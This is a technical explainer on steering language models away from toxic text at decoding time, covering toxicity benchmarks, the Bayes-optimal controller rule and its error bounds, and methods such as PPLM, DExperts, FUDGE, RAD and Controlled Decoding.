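# Steering language models away from toxic text with controllers trained on classifier labels

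## What it means to steer a model away from toxic text as it writes

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word. Software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Models trained on large collections of web pages sometimes continue with insults, slurs or threats, even after a harmless opening. Researchers use the term "detoxification" for making such output rarer.

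One approach steers a language model, called the base model, without changing its parameters. A second, smaller model, the controller, shifts the base model's next-token probabilities at every step so that wordings that tend to end in abuse come up less often. Developers often train the controller on texts that the base model wrote and an automatic toxicity classifier scored. The classifier learned from people's ratings of online comments, so the controller learns from human judgement only indirectly.

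### From probabilities to text

Language models work in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. The prompt plus whatever text has followed it so far is the prefix. For a given prefix the model outputs one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

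P(v | prefix) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Software then samples: it draws one token at random, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. The new token joins the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the draw lands on a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens drawn gives the probability of the whole continuation.

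The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn these distributions into text while the model runs. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which is simple but tends to produce repetitive prose and can miss a good sentence that starts with a less likely word. Plain sampling draws from the whole distribution, so it occasionally picks an implausible token. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold p, so the number of candidates grows when the distribution is flat and shrinks when it is peaked. A temperature setting makes the whole distribution flatter or sharper. The toxicity experiments in this section use nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

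Steering adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens (the logits) before one is sampled. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the base model gives "her" a probability of 0.6, "his" 0.3 and everything else 0.1 (the numbers are invented). A controller that cuts the weight of "her" to a quarter leaves weights of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to probabilities of about 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18. Subtracting log 4, about 1.39, from the logit of "her" has the same effect. A strength setting scales this subtraction, so doubling the strength here would change the factor from 1/4 to 1/16.

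The word "her" is harmless, but the sentence may be likely to turn toxic after it. A list of banned words is therefore not enough, and a controller has to respond to the sentence's probable endings.

### What counts as toxic

Most of this research borrows its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service gives separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

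Jigsaw made Perspective API for comment sections, where moderators and publishers use its scores to sort readers' comments. By 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, and its engineers noticed sudden spikes from AI companies scoring text in bulk, according to an interview excerpted by OODA Loop. Jigsaw is closing the service at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

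A toxicity classifier is a model that assigns a text a number between 0 and 1. To train one, developers ask several people whether each comment is toxic, then adjust the classifier's parameters until its output matches their answers. In Civil Comments, a public set of about two million comments from news sites, the toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic, according to Hugging Face's *Civil Comments* page. Three to ten people rated most comments, and if seven out of ten called a comment toxic, a classifier would learn to output about 0.7 for it, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

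Perspective's own training data is larger and mostly private. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version that reads raw bytes instead of tokens, which makes it harder to evade with misspellings and emoji. They first trained it on general web text and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them in English.

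The resulting score reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 need not be nastier than one scoring 0.5. A crude insult that every rater would flag can therefore score higher than a much crueller remark that raters disagree about. Welbl and colleagues add that ratings depend on who is rating and on the context the rater imagines, and that the definition leaves out harms such as stereotypes that appear only across many texts. Classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of some dialects and of texts that mention minority groups.

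### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Researchers can use a classifier to measure how often a model writes toxic text. Most use the benchmark from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues built it from sentences in OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored the sentences with Perspective API. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic by Perspective's score and 77,000 are not.

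The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective API scores them. Two numbers come out:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It describes how bad the worst case gets.
- Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts. On the toxic prompts, the scores were 0.75 and 0.88. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had almost the same scores.

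GPT-2's score of 0.48 is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are. If every continuation had the same chance q of being toxic, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − (1 − q)^25, which reaches 0.48 when q is about 2.6%. The true average is somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but the metric still greatly magnifies rare events. That is arguably right for a product with many users, where rare events happen daily. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher at least once from every model they tried, including detoxified ones. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others merely ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

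Later datasets extend the design beyond English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists one with 425,000 prompts in 17 languages and another in 28 languages, annotated by native speakers.

A model could get a good toxicity score by writing gibberish or repeating one polite sentence, so experiments usually also report perplexity and distinct n-grams. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, although repetitive text also scores low. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different single words, pairs or triples in a prompt's continuations divided by the length of the text, so a low score means repetition.

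Steering methods should also be judged on fluency and diversity, because reducing toxicity can make both worse. One variant that Liu and colleagues tried on GPT-2 Large cut the probability of toxicity from 0.52 to 0.19, but perplexity rose from about 25 to 52 and the score for distinct triples fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

### The alternatives, and what they cost

One simpler alternative to steering is to filter the training data by scoring every document for toxicity, dropping the worst, and training on the rest. Welbl and colleagues did this with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Dropping documents that scored above 0.2 kept 85% of the corpus, while a threshold of 0.05 kept only 22%. Each version required training a new model from scratch, which took about five days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores. Doing that just to adjust a toxicity threshold would be impractical at the scale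 of current models.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, takes less computing power. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents from a balanced set of about 150,000, and its probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The developer needs access to the model's parameters and enough computing power to update them, and has to repeat the training for each new model.

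A third option is to let the model finish, score the text for toxicity, and try again if the score is too high. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require extra generation. If a fraction a of continuations is acceptable, the expected number of tries is 1/a, so the extra generation is negligible for a harmless prompt and large for one whose continuations are nearly always unacceptable. The user also sees nothing until a complete text has passed.

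Decoding-time steering needs the next-token probabilities and extra computation at every token, and the amount of computation depends heavily on the design. PPLM, an early method that uses a classifier's gradients to alter the base model's internal state as it generates text, took 14 seconds per text in Gehman and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Liu and colleagues' method changes only the output probabilities, so they could apply it to a small GPT-3 model through OpenAI's public interface, which exposed just the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Even with that limit, the probability of toxicity dropped from 0.52 to 0.11.

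Welbl and colleagues tested three of the approaches on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model, using Perspective API as the judge, the system that scores outputs in an evaluation. For rejection, they used a separate classifier and allowed up to four tries, keeping the best output if none passed.

| Method | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
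| Unmodified model | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Steering with PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Rejection, up to four tries | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Rejection easily beats PPLM in the table, which weakens the case for steering on effectiveness alone. The table doesn't settle the matter, because PPLM is an old method and newer controllers do better. But a controller that is no more effective than generating four samples and filtering them needs some other justification, such as speed or the ability to show text as it is generated. Rejection can also be combined with other methods. Adding it to the most heavily filtered model lowered the figure for toxic prompts to 0.08.

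Developers of current models report the other three approaches in some form. Nearly all of them filter their training data, though what they filter out varies. *Apertus* (2025) describes the most explicit case, in which the developers of an open multilingual model trained toxicity classifiers for individual languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions filtering for quality and safety, with keyword rules and classifiers to catch illegal material. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) also lists safety filtering.

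Developers can also train the model further. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training measures meant to align the model with Google's content policies, and reports tests of the model without an output filter. Beam's developers trained a separate safety model, then distilled it and a more capable model into the final system, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic fine-tunes towards a written constitution and adds classifiers that block some requests or pass them to another model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar combination of trained refusals and system-level classifiers. These classifiers are similar to rejection, but they guard against dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons rather than rudeness.

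None of these measures is a controller that adjusts each token for toxicity. Companies don't publish everything they run, so this is only weak evidence that they don't use one, but most of what is public about such controllers comes from research on small models such as GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B.

### The pipeline in five steps

Designs differ in detail, but training a controller on classifier labels generally goes like this:

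1. **Sample.** The base model writes continuations for a collection of prompts, often several per prompt, because the same opening can end well or badly.
2. **Label.** A toxicity classifier, here the labelling classifier, scores each continuation. The developer either keeps the score between 0 and 1 as a soft label or applies a cut-off to get a hard label, toxic or not.
3. **Fit the controller.** Training adjusts the controller until it can estimate, from an unfinished text, how the finished one is likely to score.
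4. **Steer.** At each new token the controller shifts the base model's probabilities, by an amount that depends on the strength, and the software samples from the result.
5. **Measure.** The steered and unsteered models continue prompts that played no part in training. A judge scores both sets for toxicity, and perplexity and distinct n-grams show how much fluency and variety the steering cost.

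## The calculation the controller has to approximate

To steer a text, a controller has to estimate, for each candidate token, how likely the text is to end up non-toxic if it continues with that token. Bayes' theorem then determines how much to raise or lower each token's probability. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) derived this rule for any yes-or-no test of a finished text in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, and trained a small network to approximate it. They tested their method, NADO, on required keywords and formal translation rather than toxicity, but the same mathematics applies to toxicity.

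### The ideal rule

Write p for the base model's probabilities. Let C(text) be 1 if the labelling classifier judges a finished text non-toxic and 0 if it judges it toxic. The success probability R(prefix) is the probability that the base model, going on from the prefix without any steering, finishes with a text for which C is 1:

R(prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) × C(prefix + continuation),

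where the sum runs over every possible continuation. For a finished text, R is simply C.

The goal is to sample from the base model on the condition that the text turns out non-toxic. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of token v under that condition is

p(v | prefix) × P(non-toxic | prefix + v) / P(non-toxic | prefix).

Both probabilities of a non-toxic ending are success probabilities, so the steered probability is

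q*(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) × R(prefix + v) / R(prefix).

Tokens that raise the success probability gain weight, and tokens that lower it lose weight. The controller adds log R(prefix + v) to the logit of each token v. It can ignore the denominator, which is the same for every token and so cancels in the softmax.

Suppose the base model has just two candidate tokens after some prompt. Token A has probability 0.6, and 50% of its continuations succeed. Token B has probability 0.4, and 90% of its continuations succeed. Then R(prefix) is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, and the rule gives A a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.66, or about 0.45.

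| Token | Base probability | R after the token | Steered probability | Steered with R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Counting texts gives the same answer. If the base model writes 100 texts from this point, about 60 start with A, and 30 of those are non-toxic. About 40 start with B, and 36 of those are non-toxic. If we discard the 34 toxic texts, 30 of the remaining 66 start with A, which is about 45%.

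So a perfect controller would produce exactly the same distribution of texts as rejection with unlimited tries. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) also shows that this form of rejection is exact. But rejection needs 1/0.66, or about 1.5, tries per text in this example, while the controller needs one pass. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gap can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Rejection would take about a million tries if each token of a 20-token text had an even chance of spoiling it, though toxicity is seldom that hard to avoid.

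The last column of the table shows a common way to strengthen the steering, which is to replace R with a power of R. This would be unnecessary with exact values and yes-or-no verdicts, because any token that completes a toxic text would have R = 0 and the plain rule would never choose it. Using a power of R makes sense only because real controllers work with estimates.

### Why this is the smallest change to the base model

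The ideal rule avoids toxic text while changing the base model as little as possible. A model that always writes the same polite sentence also avoids toxic text, but it changes the base model more than necessary.

To see this, multiply the rule over all the tokens of a text. Every R in the middle appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels, which leaves

q*(text) = p(text) × C(text) / R(prompt).

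Toxic texts get probability zero, and the probability of every other text grows by the same factor, 1/0.66 or about 1.5 in the example. The relative odds of the permitted texts therefore don't change. Kim and colleagues describe a base model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences are permitted, the ratio is still 100 after steering.

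The usual measure of the disturbance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(text) × log(q(text) / p(text)).

It averages, over the texts that q produces, the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under q than under p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now take any distribution q that never produces a toxic text. For every text it can produce, p(text) equals R(prompt) × q*(text), and substituting this into the formula gives

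KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − log R(prompt).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero only when q is q*, and positive otherwise. So q* is the unique closest distribution, at a distance of −log R(prompt). This distance is smaller for prompts with fewer continuations to avoid. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.42 in the two-token example and about 0.03 for a prompt from which 97% of continuations are fine.

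Only about 0.04 of the 0.42 divergence comes from the choice between A and B. Most of the rest comes from steering the tokens after A, where half of the possible texts are toxic. Squaring R raises the divergence at the choice between A and B from 0.04 to 0.16.

Meng and colleagues write the objective as KL(p‖q), which averages over the base model's own texts. Some of those texts are toxic, and every permitted q gives them probability zero, so the divergence is always infinite and can't be used to choose among the permitted q. Their formula for q* is still correct, but it solves the problem with the arguments reversed, KL(q‖p), which is how Kim and colleagues state it.

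The same argument works for a single token. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), a paper on forcing output into a fixed format, shows that deleting the forbidden tokens and rescaling the rest gives the allowed distribution closest to the base model's for that one choice. But doing this at every step does not give the closest distribution over whole texts. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". If software deletes the word only when it comes up, the base model can still write that a plague of mosquitoes raises the risk of something, and then has to finish the sentence some other way. The closest distribution over whole texts would make that opening rarer.

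### Why nobody can compute R exactly

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible continuations of 20 tokens. Computing R exactly requires the probability and the verdict for each of them, and the controller needs a separate R for every candidate token at every step.

Sampling 100 continuations of token A would typically estimate the share that end well to within about 0.05 of the true 0.5. But doing this for 50,000 candidates takes five million continuations to choose one token. Checking only the most probable candidates would take fewer, and some methods do sample ahead during generation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) objects that such sampling is slow and gives noisy estimates when the attribute is rare.

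Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are base models and tests, each quick to compute, for which no quick token-by-token model can match the ideal distribution. Their proof uses a base model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a test that checks the solution. To write only puzzles with valid solutions, a model would have to recognise from the puzzle alone whether it has one. This worst-case result doesn't imply that toxicity is equally hard, and it is probably much easier to predict whether a sentence will turn abusive than whether a logic puzzle has a solution.

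To look ahead, Weng and colleagues replace the base model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of sequences. If the classifier is also simple enough, they can compute the whole sum exactly. The error then comes from the mismatch between the two models and from the simplicity of the classifier.

NADO trains a network to estimate R, using the classifier's label for each sampled text as the target for every prefix of that text. A single label is a poor estimate of R because it can only be 0 or 1, but the labels of many texts that share a prefix average out to R. The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs R. Some error remains because the samples and the network's size are limited.

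### How errors in R add up

Meng and colleagues prove two bounds on how far a controller with imperfect estimates can stray from the ideal. Both assume that every estimate is within a factor d of the true R. For d = 1.05, a true value of 0.50 has to come out between about 0.476 and 0.525. If q is the distribution that the controller produces and L the number of tokens, then

KL(q*‖q) < (2L + 2) ln d.

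The bound is much tighter if the estimates are also consistent from step to step, which means that the value for a prefix equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

Σ p(v | prefix) × R(prefix + v) = R(prefix).

True success probabilities always satisfy this equation, which is how the 0.66 in the example came about. For consistent estimates, the length drops out:

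KL(q*‖q) < 2 ln d.

For d = 1.05 and 20 tokens, the limits are about 2.05 and 0.10. At a divergence of 2.05, a typical text from the ideal distribution is nearly eight times less likely under the controller, and at 0.10 it is about 10% less likely.

The difference arises because the software rescales the steered probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Exact values need no rescaling, but a ratio of two estimates can be off by a factor of up to d², so each of the L steps can add up to 2 ln d to the divergence. Errors at the beginning and end add another 2 ln d. Consistent estimates also need no rescaling, and the values in between cancel as they do in the ideal rule, so only errors at the two ends add to the divergence.

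The looser bound is pessimistic, but errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a base model that picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every step, and a test that fails any text containing *c*. The ideal controller picks *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimates are exact except that those following an *a* are 5% too high, the controller picks *a* with probability 0.512. The resulting divergence is only about 0.006 over 20 tokens, but it keeps growing and after about 330 tokens exceeds 0.10, the limit for consistent estimates at any length. The standard toxicity benchmark uses continuations of at most 20 tokens, so an error of this kind would hardly affect its results.

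The timing of an error in the controller's estimates can matter more than its size. In another of their examples, the estimates are never off by more than a factor of two, but they lag one token behind the true values. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same value, so the controller changes nothing.

The condition on d is also strict because it concerns relative error. Where the true R is 0.01, the estimate has to lie between about 0.0095 and 0.0105. If toxic texts dominate the samples, accurate estimates are hardest to get for dangerous prefixes. Where R is zero, the estimate has to be zero too, but a network that outputs probabilities normally gets close to zero without reaching it, so a trained controller can still let some toxic endings through.

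Above all, both bounds assume the classifier's labels are correct. R is the probability of passing the labelling classifier, not of writing something people would find acceptable, so even a controller with perfect estimates would reproduce the classifier's errors. Meng and colleagues list the need for a good classifier among their method's limitations.

### Training for consistency

The cross-entropy loss doesn't force a network's estimates to be consistent, so NADO adds a regulariser to it. For each prefix, the regulariser compares the network's estimate with the weighted average of its estimates one token later. It treats the two numbers as the probabilities of heads for two biased coins and penalises the KL divergence between them. If a network gave A and B their correct values of 0.5 and 0.9 but gave the prefix 0.70, the regulariser would compare 0.66 with 0.70 and add a penalty of about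 0.004. This needs no extra labels, because both numbers come from the network and the base model.

A coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty. Meng and colleagues used 0.1 for translation and 1.0 for keywords. In *BOOST*, Tian, Zhang and Peng (2023) adapted NADO to make sentences more sensible and chose λ from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The penalty helps only alongside a loss that pulls the estimates towards the verdicts, because a network that outputs 0.66 for every prefix is perfectly consistent but leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

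In keyword tasks with GPT-2 Large, Meng and colleagues found that long training without the penalty left the share of required keywords intact but damaged the quality of the text, and that the penalty made quality considerably more robust. In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a version whose estimates satisfy the equation by construction. On the development set, with a smaller GPT-2 as the controller, this exact version scored 28.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written reference sentences, against 31.6 for a version with the penalty and 30.8 for the original NADO. Lu and colleagues suggest that forced consistency spreads mistakes, so if the first estimate is too high, later ones can rise above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The tighter bound is therefore a good reason to encourage consistency, but apparently not to enforce it at the expense of accuracy.

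Raising the strength breaks consistency even when the estimates are perfect. In the two-token example, the squared values average 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.474, but the square of 0.66 is about 0.436. Neither bound covers a controller that uses squared values, because those values can differ from R by far more than a small factor.

Rohatgi and colleagues accept inconsistent estimates. At each step their algorithm, VGB, can add a token or delete the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimates. If the true verdict is available for finished texts, VGB's output approaches the ideal distribution even though the estimates for unfinished texts stay wrong by a constant factor. They tested VGB without the true verdicts, on a small model that completes strings of brackets. The unsteered model closed all the brackets correctly 3% of the time, compared with 58% for token-by-token steering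 and 93% for VGB. But VGB took 393 steps on average, compared with 17 for token-by-token steering. An application also can't safely show users VGB's text as it is generated, because VGB may still delete it, so VGB loses one of steering's advantages over rejection.

### Softer targets

The rule so far forbids every text that the classifier calls toxic. Meng and colleagues also give a version in which a chosen share r of texts has to be non-toxic. It multiplies the probability of every non-toxic text by α = r / R(prompt) and of every toxic one by β = (1 − r) / (1 − R(prompt)). For single tokens, this means replacing R in the ideal rule, above and below the line, with

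αR + β(1 − R).

In the two-token example, setting r to 0.9 makes α about 1.36 and β about 0.29, which gives A and B probabilities of roughly 0.50 each. These fall between the base model's probabilities (0.6 and 0.4) and the strict rule's (0.45 and 0.55). Setting r to 0.66 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the strict rule. Meng and colleagues tested only the strict version. The softer version has an added practical difficulty because α and β depend on R(prompt), so an error in that estimate affects every later step.

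Another way to soften the target is to replace the classifier's yes-or-no verdict with its score. Tian and colleagues define R as the expected score of the finished text, and the formula for the steered probabilities stays the same. Weng and colleagues do this for toxicity, treating the score as the probability that a text is non-toxic. Each text's probability under the base model is then weighted by its score. If the base model finds two texts equally likely and they score 0.9 and 0.3 for non-toxicity, the ideal controller still writes the second a third as often as the first. A developer who uses scores may therefore want stronger steering than the plain rule provides, even if the estimates of R are exact.

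## Choosing the kind of controller

Researchers have estimated success probabilities with gradients, pairs of language models, classifiers of unfinished text and a simplified copy of the base model. These designs differ greatly in how much they slow generation and in whose writing they learn to predict.

### Gradients and paired language models

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model, 2019) adds a small classifier to the base model's last hidden layer, whose activations the model uses to compute its logits. Developers train the classifier on labelled texts to recognise the attribute they want, such as non-toxicity. During generation, PPLM uses the gradient of the classifier's output to shift the activations in the direction that makes the attribute more probable, then runs the base model again to get new logits.

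Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, count two forward passes and one backward pass through the base model for every token PPLM generates. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so PPLM needs about four times the computation of unsteered generation. In practice the slowdown is much larger. Weng and colleagues list it as 40 times, a figure taken from earlier work, and Gehman and colleagues' timings give 70 times. Deng and Raffel assume only one gradient update per token, which may explain part of the gap. A larger base model doesn't reduce the factor, because all the extra computation happens inside the base model.

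PPLM also looks only one token ahead. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) tested it on completing rhymed couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, where a line has to end on the right sound after exactly ten syllables. PPLM failed on all 154. Yang and Klein suspect that the last hidden layer doesn't hold information about metre and rhyme in a form that a small classifier can use. Toxicity may be easier to detect from that layer, but a method that ignores how the sentence will continue still matches the ideal rule poorly.

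GeDi (2020) leaves the base model's hidden layers alone. It relies on class-conditional language models, which developers train to write like one class of text, in this case toxic or non-toxic comments. Such a model can also serve as a classifier. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / (P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)).

If the non-toxic model assigns a prefix plus a candidate token three times the probability that the toxic model does, the estimate is 0.75. A language model outputs probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so one pass per class covers every candidate. Deng and Raffel estimate that using GPT-2 Medium in this role, with GPT-2 Large as the base model, takes 1.9 times the computation of the base model alone.

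DExperts, the method by Liu and colleagues that earlier sections mentioned, also uses two language models. The expert learns from non-toxic comments and the anti-expert from toxic ones. If their logits for token v are z⁺(v) and z⁻(v), the steered logit is

z(v) + α × (z⁺(v) − z⁻(v)),

where α is the strength. A token gains probability if the expert finds it likelier than the anti-expert does, and style that the two sets of comments share largely cancels out.

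This formula resembles the ideal rule but steers more strongly. Suppose the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of the base model's own non-toxic and toxic texts. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of their probabilities for a token would then be the factor by which that token changes the odds of a non-toxic ending, R / (1 − R). In the earlier two-token example, R was 0.5 after token A and 0.9 after token B, which gives odds of 1 and 9. A strength of 1 would therefore give A and B probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 under the ideal rule.

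According to Deng and Raffel, DExperts takes three times as much computation as the base model alone when all three of its models are GPT-2 Large. DetoxiGen, the method in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), needs less memory than DExperts. It has no expert, and its anti-expert is the base model with 100 trainable vectors placed before the prompt. Niu and colleagues trained only these vectors, about 128,000 numbers for GPT-2 Large, on roughly 160,000 comments that most annotators had called toxic. Computation doesn't fall as much as memory, because the anti-expert still runs the full base model a second time.

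DetoxiGen works on probabilities instead of logits. If p is the base model's probability for a token and p⁻ is the anti-expert's, the new value is p + α(p − p⁻), with negative results set to zero. Niu and colleagues chose α = 5. A token with p = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.5 would get 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, so DetoxiGen would remove it. Because the method has no expert to compare with the anti-expert, it may also penalise words that are merely typical of online comments.

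### Classifiers of unfinished text

Yang and Klein's FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) estimates the success probability directly. Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict the yes-or-no label of the finished text from every prefix, as NADO later did. During generation, FUDGE applies the ideal rule with the classifier's estimates in place of the true R. It appends each of the base model's 200 most probable tokens to the prefix, runs the classifier on each result, multiplies each token's base-model probability by the classifier's output, and rescales the products to sum to 1.

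One of the couplets shows the effect of looking ahead. The line had to rhyme with "fear", and after seven syllables the word "clear" would already have fitted the sentence. FUDGE steered GPT-2 Medium to write "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. FUDGE completed 44% of the couplets correctly, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned for the task. Yang and Klein's classifiers were small recurrent networks, so scoring 200 candidates took little compute. They did not test toxicity, but when steering towards a topic, FUDGE wrote 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours on the same hardware.

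To control several attributes at once, FUDGE adds the logarithm of its estimate for each attribute to the logits, which is correct if the attributes are independent of each other given the text so far. Yang and Klein mention the option of multiplying these logarithms by a strength setting, but they chose not to because it departs from Bayes' theorem.

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, applies a similar idea to toxicity with a larger classifier. Deng and Raffel replaced the output layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, with a single output. They trained this model on two million human-rated comments to predict the final rating from every prefix. At each step, RAD appends each of the base model's k most probable tokens to the prefix, with k set to 20 or 50, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for each result. If higher scores mean less toxic, the steered logit is

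z(v) + β × score(prefix + v),

where β is the strength.

RAD adds the score itself to the logit, while the ideal rule adds the logarithm of R. RAD therefore responds to differences between scores rather than their ratios. At β = 50, raising a candidate's score from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies its weight by about 1.65, and so does raising it from 0.90 to 0.91. Under the ideal rule, the first change would double the weight and the second would add about 1%. At this strength, RAD separates safe candidates more sharply than the ideal rule does, and dangerous candidates less sharply.

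Scoring 20 candidates with a transformer would take a lot of computation if the transformer had to reprocess the whole text for each one. RAD uses a unidirectional model, in which a token's internal values don't depend on later tokens, so software can store those values and process only the new candidate. For a 20-token continuation with 20 candidates per step, the controller processes 400 tokens. Without stored values it would process 4,200, even ignoring the prompt.

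RAD still needs an estimated 3.4 times as much computation as GPT-2 Large alone. When the same small controller steers the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the factor falls to 1.03. With LLaMA, the factor is 1.01 for GeDi and 1.02 for DExperts, but still 4 for PPLM. These figures count only arithmetic operations. Copying the stored values for each candidate also takes up memory, which reduces the number of texts a machine can generate at once.

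A small controller is easy to reuse across base models only if they split text into the same tokens it does. GPT-2 Small and LLaMA use different tokens. Deng and Raffel suspect that this mismatch distorts the scores and partly explains why RAD was less effective on LLaMA than on GPT-2 Large. They recommend building the controller from a small model in the base model's own family.

### Whose continuations the controller learns from

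GeDi, DExperts, DetoxiGen and RAD learned from comments that people wrote and other people rated. These labels avoid the errors of an automatic classifier, and developers don't have to sample any text. But a controller trained this way estimates how commenters tend to finish a given opening, while R concerns how the base model would finish it. For example, a commenter may be much more likely to follow "You people are" with an insult than a model in the middle of writing a wedding speech. The controller would then steer away from insults that the model was unlikely to write, and it could also miss toxic patterns specific to the base model.

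The alternative is to sample continuations from the base model and label them automatically, as Yang and Klein did for poetry with a program that checked metre and rhyme. For toxicity, a classifier supplies the labels. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) support this choice with a proof in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. If the training texts come from the base model, training the controller to predict the finished text's score from each prefix leads, under some technical conditions, to the same kind of solution as training it on the true expected scores. The proof doesn't apply to comments written by people.

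Their method, Controlled Decoding, trains a prefix scorer, V, to predict the reward that a finished text will receive if the base model continues from a given prefix. The reward can be any score, including one from a toxicity classifier. To steer single tokens, Mudgal and colleagues maximise λ times the expected gain in reward, minus the KL divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities. The solution is

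q(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) × exp(λ × V(prefix + v)).

RAD's rule has the same form, with β in place of λ, so its exponential is the best choice for this trade-off, even though it isn't the ideal rule for avoiding toxic texts.

The choice of reward affects how heavily the formula penalises a risky token. Suppose a candidate token has two equally likely continuations, which the labelling classifier scores 0.9 and 0.1 for non-toxicity. The soft version of the ideal rule multiplies the token's probability by the average, 0.5. If the reward is the logarithm of the score and λ is 1, Controlled Decoding multiplies it by the geometric mean, 0.3. Hard labels don't work with this reward because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single toxic continuation, however improbable, would rule out the token.

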